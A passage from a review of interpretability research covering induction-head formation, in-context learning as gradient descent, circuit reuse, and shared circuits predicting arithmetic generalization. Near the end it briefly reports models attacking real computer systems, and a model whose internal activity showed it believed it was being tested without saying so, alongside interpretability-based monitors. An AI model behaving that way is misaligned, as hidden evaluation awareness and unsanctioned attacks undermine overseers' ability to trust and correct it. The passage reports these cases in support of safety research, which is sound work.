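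With nothing clamped, the network spent a long time guessing between the two labels before its loss suddenly fell. Clamping different combinations of steps revealed three parts whose interaction seems to cause this pattern:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head matches its query to the right key.
- The induction head copies the label to the output.

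When the network had to learn only the matching or only the copying, its loss fell much more smoothly.

A product of three numbers shows why interacting parts can cause a plateau. Suppose a network must learn a, b and c so that abc = 1, and each starts at 0.1. A small increase in a raises the product by only bc = 0.01 times that increase, so the gradient is tiny. If b and c were already 1, the same increase in a would have 100 times the effect.

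The three parts also respond differently to the data. Adding more character classes delayed matching but not copying, while adding more labels delayed copying but not matching. Measuring only when the whole induction head appears would hide this difference.

Theoretical work describes the transition in more detail. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the step that copies the previous token. With softmax attention, once there is enough training data, the preferred pattern jumps from attending to everything to attending to the previous token. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the change is gradual. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In experiments, only three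 of those dimensions accounted for the induction head.

The theories differ on how long an induction head takes to form. Musat and colleagues find that the time grows with the square of the context length N. Gibson and colleagues derive a time proportional to N/log N for a different simplified network, which predicts only the state that follows each sequence.

In language models, the trend seems to be the opposite. The formula by Aoyama's team implies about 2,800 training steps for batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, but about 1,800 if the texts are twice as long. Gibson and colleagues note that their theory leaves out more sophisticated optimizers and ways of encoding position, so their formula may not apply to ordinary language-model training.

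### In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks, calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In 2022, two teams proposed that a transformer can carry out this procedure on the examples in a prompt while its own weights stay fixed. The transformer's activations would contain a small implicit model, which its layers would improve.

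*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) gives a construction of weights that use several layers to perform one step of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) shows that one layer of linear attention is enough.

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the query 3. Let the implicit model be y = wx, starting at w = 0, with the loss

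L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of examples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = (η/2)(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 5η

The prediction for the query is therefore 3 × 5η = 15η.

Now suppose that each example is a single token containing both x and y. The attention layer uses x for the keys and the query, y for the values, and η/N to scale its output. At the query, it computes

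(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × 3) = (η/2)[2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 15η

Gradient descent and attention give the same results because they add up the same products. Gradient descent multiplies each output by its input and then by the query, while attention multiplies each input by the query first and then by the output.

With η = 0.4, the prediction is 6, which is correct. But the learning rate is part of the layer's weights, so it can't adapt to each prompt. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, this layer would predict 12. Training can only find a rate that works well on average.

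More layers can take more steps. Each layer also subtracts its predictions from the example outputs, so the next layer works on the remaining error. With η = 0.1, the first layer predicts 1.5 and leaves errors of 1.5 and 3 on the two examples. A second layer with the same weights raises the prediction to 2.625.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that training produces this solution in simple cases. A single linear-attention layer trained on regression problems made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even for inputs outside its training range. Its weights also matched the construction after a correction for scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, in its setting, no other solution for one such layer does better. The deeper networks in von Oswald's study outperformed ordinary gradient descent, but their behavior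 was close to that of a variant that also transforms the inputs.

The construction requires each example's input and output to be in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before the network's performance improved, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests the layer was merging each input with its output. A previous-token head also combines neighbouring tokens, so induction and gradient descent may share this first step.

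It is much less clear that language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that ordinary training may not produce weights capable of gradient descent, even if such weights exist. The regression networks were trained and tested on the same kind of prompt, while language models train on varied text. The construction also scales its output by 1/N, so the network must adjust to the number of examples, N.

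Shen and colleagues also argue that the constructed matrices contain far more zeros than those in LLaMA-7B. This is weaker evidence, because using different coordinate axes for the same vectors can turn the zeros into nonzero values without changing the computation.

The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent adds up each example's contribution, so order makes no difference, but language models often give different answers when the examples are reordered. In LLaMA-7B, reordering the examples changed predictions from in-context learning more than it changed predictions after training on the same examples, even with variants of gradient descent that depend on order.

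Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with training LLaMA-7B on the examples. On a news classification task, the trained model was 42% accurate with eight examples and 69% with 512, while in-context learning performed comparably with far fewer examples. The two methods also favoured different tokens. These results count against an exact equivalence between the methods, but the researchers could not test every part of LLaMA-7B that might contain an implicit model, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Von Oswald's team also limits its findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

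### Three phases when the task must be inferred

Few-shot prompts often require a model to identify a task it already knows. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) created a small version of this problem with 64 classes of items and three tasks, each with its own labels for the classes. A prompt contains four labelled examples from one task, followed by a new item. The network has to infer the task from the examples and recall that task's label for the new item.

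A two-layer, attention-only transformer followed by an MLP classifier learned this in three phases.

| Phase | Accuracy | What the circuit uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Only the new item |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the examples |
| 3 | 100% | The new item and complete pairs of items and labels |

In the first phase, the network recalls the item's possible labels but cannot identify which task applies. It is more accurate in the second phase because it uses the examples' labels alone to rule out an answer. Suppose there are only two tasks, and each gives every class a different label. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to another item in the current task, so the other label must be right.

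With K classes and four examples from different classes, one of the two possible labels appears with probability 4/(K − 1). The network is right in these cases and in half of the others, so its accuracy should be

½ + 2/(K − 1)

This gives 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32. Networks that the researchers restricted to the second circuit closely matched these predictions.

The circuit may also help explain why language models sometimes perform well when the examples have random labels. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples, accuracy rose as the second circuit formed. Shuffling would not affect a circuit that ignores which label belongs to which item.

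In the third phase, the first layer combines each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second layer then collects these pairs to infer the task, instead of copying a label from one of them. Copying and task inference can therefore share their first step, which fits the evidence from HAPAX.

The phases were less visible in a network with two attention heads per layer. One head specialized in using only the new item while the other learned to use the whole context, so accuracy rose smoothly even though the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A language model that improves smoothly may therefore still undergo sudden internal changes.

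Minegishi and colleagues looked for similar circuits in GPT2-XL, using 872 film-review excerpts and two examples per prompt. Attention from labels to their reviews was stronger in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was stronger in later ones. This matches the order of the third circuit, but attention averaged over all the heads in a layer cannot show that the circuit causes the answer. The researchers also examined only the finished model, so they could not test whether it had gone through the three phases.

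### Two strategies that share a layer

A network can also keep part of a circuit when it changes strategy. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) again used prompts with two labelled characters and a third to classify. This time, each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the network could use either the examples or its memory.

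The network first learned to infer the answer from the examples in the prompt, then gradually stopped. Its final strategy used the prompt only as a list of possible answers. From that list, it chose the label it had learned for the character being tested during training, regardless of which character the label accompanied in the prompt. The researchers distinguished the two strategies by swapping the labels in the examples, which changes the answer only if the network uses the pairings of characters and labels.

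During this change, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token. The second layer stayed almost the same. It still found a label in the prompt and copied it to the output, but the first layer now gave it different information for choosing the label.

To test this, Singh and colleagues took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. For networks taken after the initial learning period, this barely changed their behavior. When they instead kept the first layer from an earlier point, the network continued to use its strategy from that point. The same second-layer weights therefore served two strategies at different times, which is direct evidence of reuse during training.

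Sharing also helps explain why the first strategy appears at all. The researchers trained a network on prompts whose labels changed every time, so it could succeed only by learning from the examples, and it improved very slowly. A network given the original network's second layer from the end of training learned the same task quickly, even though the original network had stopped using the examples by then.

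The borrowed layer might have retained something from the earlier strategy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with layers from a network whose training data never allowed it to learn from the examples. These layers also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, probably because earlier layers had not learned enough and later ones had become too specialized.

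The two strategies also compete. Once a network had fully developed the memory-based strategy, training it on data that allowed both strategies no longer made it learn from the examples. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They could stop the example-based strategy from fading by making one of the examples identical to the character the network had to classify, which made matching easier. This also worked in larger, 12-layer networks, though still on images of characters.

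Which layer a network reuses depends on the task. When Gibson's team trained networks on an intermediate number of chains, the first layer attended to the previous state both before and after memorization took over, while the second layer changed from matching to averaging. This evidence comes from circuit tracing and attention patterns, so it is less direct evidence of reuse than exchanging weights.

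The closest parallel in language models is Yin and Steinhardt's finding that some induction heads later become function-vector heads. But they tracked scores for individual heads and did not swap weights between checkpoints, so their results do not show whether the rest of the circuit stays the same when a head changes role.

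## Using shared circuits to predict where a capability carries over

If general-purpose behaviour depends on reused mechanisms, researchers should be able to predict it from those mechanisms. A model that performs a task well in one form should succeed at a new form when it uses the same circuit, and fail when it doesn't. Most of the studies described so far start with something a model can do and then look for the mechanism. In the approach described here, researchers find the circuit on the familiar form and use it to predict which answers on the new form will be right.

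Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2026) ran this test on arithmetic in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. Language models are often much worse at problems written in words than in digits, even though a person who can solve 44 + 22 can also solve "forty-four plus twenty-two".

### The same problems in digits and words

The researchers used 2,000 problems that add or subtract two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. They wrote every problem in digits, English, Spanish and Italian, and gave them to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

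To find the circuits, they paired each problem x with a version x′ that had the opposite signs, such as 44 − 22 for 44 + 22. They recorded the model's own answers to the two versions, ŷ and ŷ′, and measured its preference between these answers on any prompt z:

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

They rescaled this preference to equal 1 on the original problem and 0 on the altered one, then used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate described earlier, to score each MLP neuron's contribution at the last token of the prompt. Most circuit searches score parts by their effect on the correct answer. When a model is usually wrong, that method finds parts that could have produced the right answer rather than the parts it used.

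The digit circuit S is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits. Overlap is the Jaccard index between S and the top 1% for another format. Loading measures how much a single problem engages the digit circuit:

loading = Σ aᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S

where aᵢ is the neuron's attribution score on that problem. If a circuit had only three neurons, with scores of 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05 on an Italian problem, the loading would be 0.25. Patching those neurons should then restore about a quarter of the model's preference, if their effects simply add up.

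### Predicting formats, models and individual problems

The table shows how overlap and loading relate to accuracy. The last column gives the number of models in which problems with higher loading were significantly more likely to have right answers, with the median correlation in brackets.

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models | Loading predicts correct answers |
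|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 12 of 13 models (0.38) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 11 of 13 models (0.32) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 | 9 of 13 models (0.29) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit also belong to the digit circuit. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only 0.005. But a ranking of three formats is weak evidence, because a model's training data probably contains far more English than Italian, which could increase both overlap and accuracy for English.

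The correlations across models have a similar problem, because larger models might both be better at arithmetic in words and have more similar circuits, without one causing the other. The Italian correlation was also not statistically significant.

The results for individual problems are stronger evidence because they compare problems within the same model and format. Difficulty could still explain part of the correlation, since a problem with three long numbers might reduce loading and cause more errors.

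De Varda and colleagues also tested the circuits by patching. While a model read the problem with opposite signs, they set the neurons in the digit circuit to their activity from the original problem, then measured how much of the preference for the original answer returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch tended to restore more of the preference on problems the model answered correctly. This correlation was significant in 32 of the combinations, and it was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

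The circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading on a circuit found from correctly answered digit problems correlated with accuracy at 0.30 to 0.38 in the three languages. For a circuit found from wrongly answered problems, the correlations were −0.05 to 0.11, though this circuit came from only 400 problems instead of 1,600. When the researchers chose problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, each format's circuit predicted correct answers in all the others, as we would expect if the formats share an arithmetic circuit.

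### Why failure is easier to predict

Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low. It rose with loading, but individual outcomes became harder to predict. Suppose a model solves 2% of low-loading problems and 40% of high-loading ones (invented numbers). Predicting failure every time would be right for 98% of the first group but only 60% of the second.

The digit circuit may be necessary for most of these problems but not sufficient. A model must also interpret the number words and write the answer, and it can fail at either step. Llama-3.1-8B made similar errors on calendar questions, where it often computed the right sum with its shared addition neurons but converted it to the wrong month.

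However, failure is easy to predict when accuracy is low. At the median Italian accuracy of 6.8%, always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time, so loading is useful only if it improves on this baseline.

### Comparison with probes and answer entropy

The researchers compared loading with four simpler predictors in Llama-3.1-8B to see whether it adds anything to them. Two were probes trained on digit problems to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The others were the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

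In all three languages, loading explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as either probe, even though the probes were trained on 2,000 labelled examples. Those examples were all in digits, so the comparison doesn't show that loading would outperform a probe trained on number words.

Entropy was at least as good a predictor as loading. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation and entropy for 11.9%. The figures were 5.3% and 20.4% in Spanish, and 6.0% and 11.1% in Italian. Entropy is also easier to calculate and doesn't require labelled answers. But adding loading to all the other measures still improved the predictions, so it contains some information that entropy does not.

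De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the method works or when it should fail. They also haven't linked the neurons to an algorithm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% is about 4,600 neurons, and two formats could use many of the same neurons for different computations. A test using only the 28 addition neurons that Feucht's team found in this model would show whether neurons whose computation researchers partly understand also predict success.

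### Consistent circuits within a task

An earlier attempt at prediction asked whether a model uses a consistent circuit for all versions of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks and gives every edge in the model a score for each one:

c(e) = average of [L(model without edge e) − L(intact model)]

where L is a measure of performance. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their edge scores, and circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts.

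Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on 64 kinds of addition, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. Subtasks with correlations of at least 0.6 formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, which suggests that the model processes the two orders differently. Reversing the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. The number of groups depends on the threshold, with only one group at 0.4, but a visualization without a threshold showed similar groups.

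A model can generalize well across subtasks even when it uses different circuits for them. Phi-1.5 used different circuits for logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator was "not", parentheses made no difference to the right answer, but adding them reduced accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer, and accuracy stayed stable even though the circuits differed. A researcher therefore has to know which subtasks should use the same procedure before treating a difference in circuits as a warning. Sun's method predicts average performance on a subtask, but not whether a particular answer is right.

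### Checking a known mechanism on unfamiliar prompts

Loading measures how much a model uses certain neurons, without checking what they compute. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still computes the variables it uses to solve familiar versions of a task. In one of the paper's five tasks, the model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The relevant variables are whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one.

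The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where a model stores such variables on ordinary prompts. They then made changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict which answers would still be right. Their best method takes the value v of a variable from the new prompt and inserts it into several familiar prompts. The score is

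average over b of P(y | v, b)

where y is the model's answer to the new prompt and b is the rest of the activity on a familiar prompt. If the inserted value makes the model give y with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three familiar prompts, the score is 0.8. A high score suggests that the model computed the variable in its usual way.

This method improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, including confidence scores. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Knowing what a circuit computes may therefore allow better predictions than knowing only which neurons it contains. But the method requires a verified mechanism for each task, and few tasks have one.

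### The missing test for in-context learning

No one appears to have run a comparable test on in-context learning. Researchers could select heads using few-shot tasks that a model performs well, then measure how much those heads contribute to each answer on a different task. If a shared mechanism supports both tasks, their contribution should predict which answers are right. A related finding is that successful prompts activate lexical task heads more strongly, but that comparison was between prompts for the same task.

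Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, made a narrower kind of prediction. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that had to label sentences using made-up words. For example, "foo" might follow sentences about pleasant experiences and "bar" those about unpleasant ones. The circuit works like a small lookup table:

1. Around 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as "unpleasant", into the residual stream at its label.
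2. At the end of the prompt, around 90 reader heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes.
3. The reader heads copy the labels whose classes match.

The three models used the same steps, though different heads carried them out. Gao and Gao used a softmax formula to describe how much attention each reader head pays to the matching labels, and estimated the formula's constants from prompts with 12 examples. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the formula also predicted attention on prompts with only one example per class.

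The same constants failed on longer prompts. Each head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, so each label receives less when a prompt contains more matches. If that amount is 60%, three matches receive 20% each and six receive 10% each. The experiment helps predict where heads attend across different prompts, but not which answers will be right on a new task.

### Editing shared parts and anticipating failures

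Reuse also means that changing how a model does one task can affect how it does others. Model editing, like some safety interventions, is meant to alter a particular fact or behaviour without affecting others. Li and Subramani point out that such applications assume circuits are modular. They found that removing one task's component circuit harms other tasks about as much as the task itself, which counts against this assumption. Lan's team likewise found that heads identified from number sequences were necessary for arithmetic.

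Removing a part can also have mixed effects on a single task. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that reduce the probability of the most recent label in the prompt. Removing them almost tripled the right label's average log-probability advantage over the wrong one, but left the model biased towards the most recent label. A developer who checked only the average would see an improvement and miss the bias.

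More selective changes are sometimes possible. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model was given 16 examples of sums with answers that were one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and followed this pattern 86% of the time. After the researchers removed six heads, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. It needed those heads to add the extra one, but not to do ordinary addition.

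Most of this evidence comes from removing parts completely. A small change to a part's weights may do less damage, so these results show which side effects to test for, but not how large they will be. Editing individual neurons might cause fewer side effects than editing whole components, because neuron circuits are more specific. But these circuits also vary so much between examples that an edit might not change the behaviour reliably.

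Knowing that a model reuses a circuit could also help developers anticipate failures. De Varda and colleagues suggest finding a circuit on tasks the model does well, then measuring how much the model uses it on tasks it does less well. For example, models write better code in Python than in OCaml, so low use of a Python circuit might identify OCaml problems that need extra checks. The researchers have not yet tested this outside arithmetic.

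### Complete explanations and nearer-term tools

Predicting behaviour on any task would require a much more complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic's interpretability team long treated such an account as its main goal. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that producing one had proved difficult and that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within 18 months.

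The change also reflects more urgent needs. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Lindsey also cites the need to find out why models have behaved in unwanted ways, including attacking real computer systems.

Tools that translate internal activity into text are proving more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model describes a vector from the residual stream in words, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6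 before its release and found cases where its internal activity indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it did not say so. Such a description can help detect a problem without identifying the circuit that caused it, so it wouldn't by itself show whether two tasks share a mechanism.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

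In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about detailed explanations, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. On this view, many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions actually respond to things that belong together. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, it would be easier to tell whether a shared neuron does the same thing in two tasks, but predicting a model's answer would still require knowing how thousands of neurons work together.
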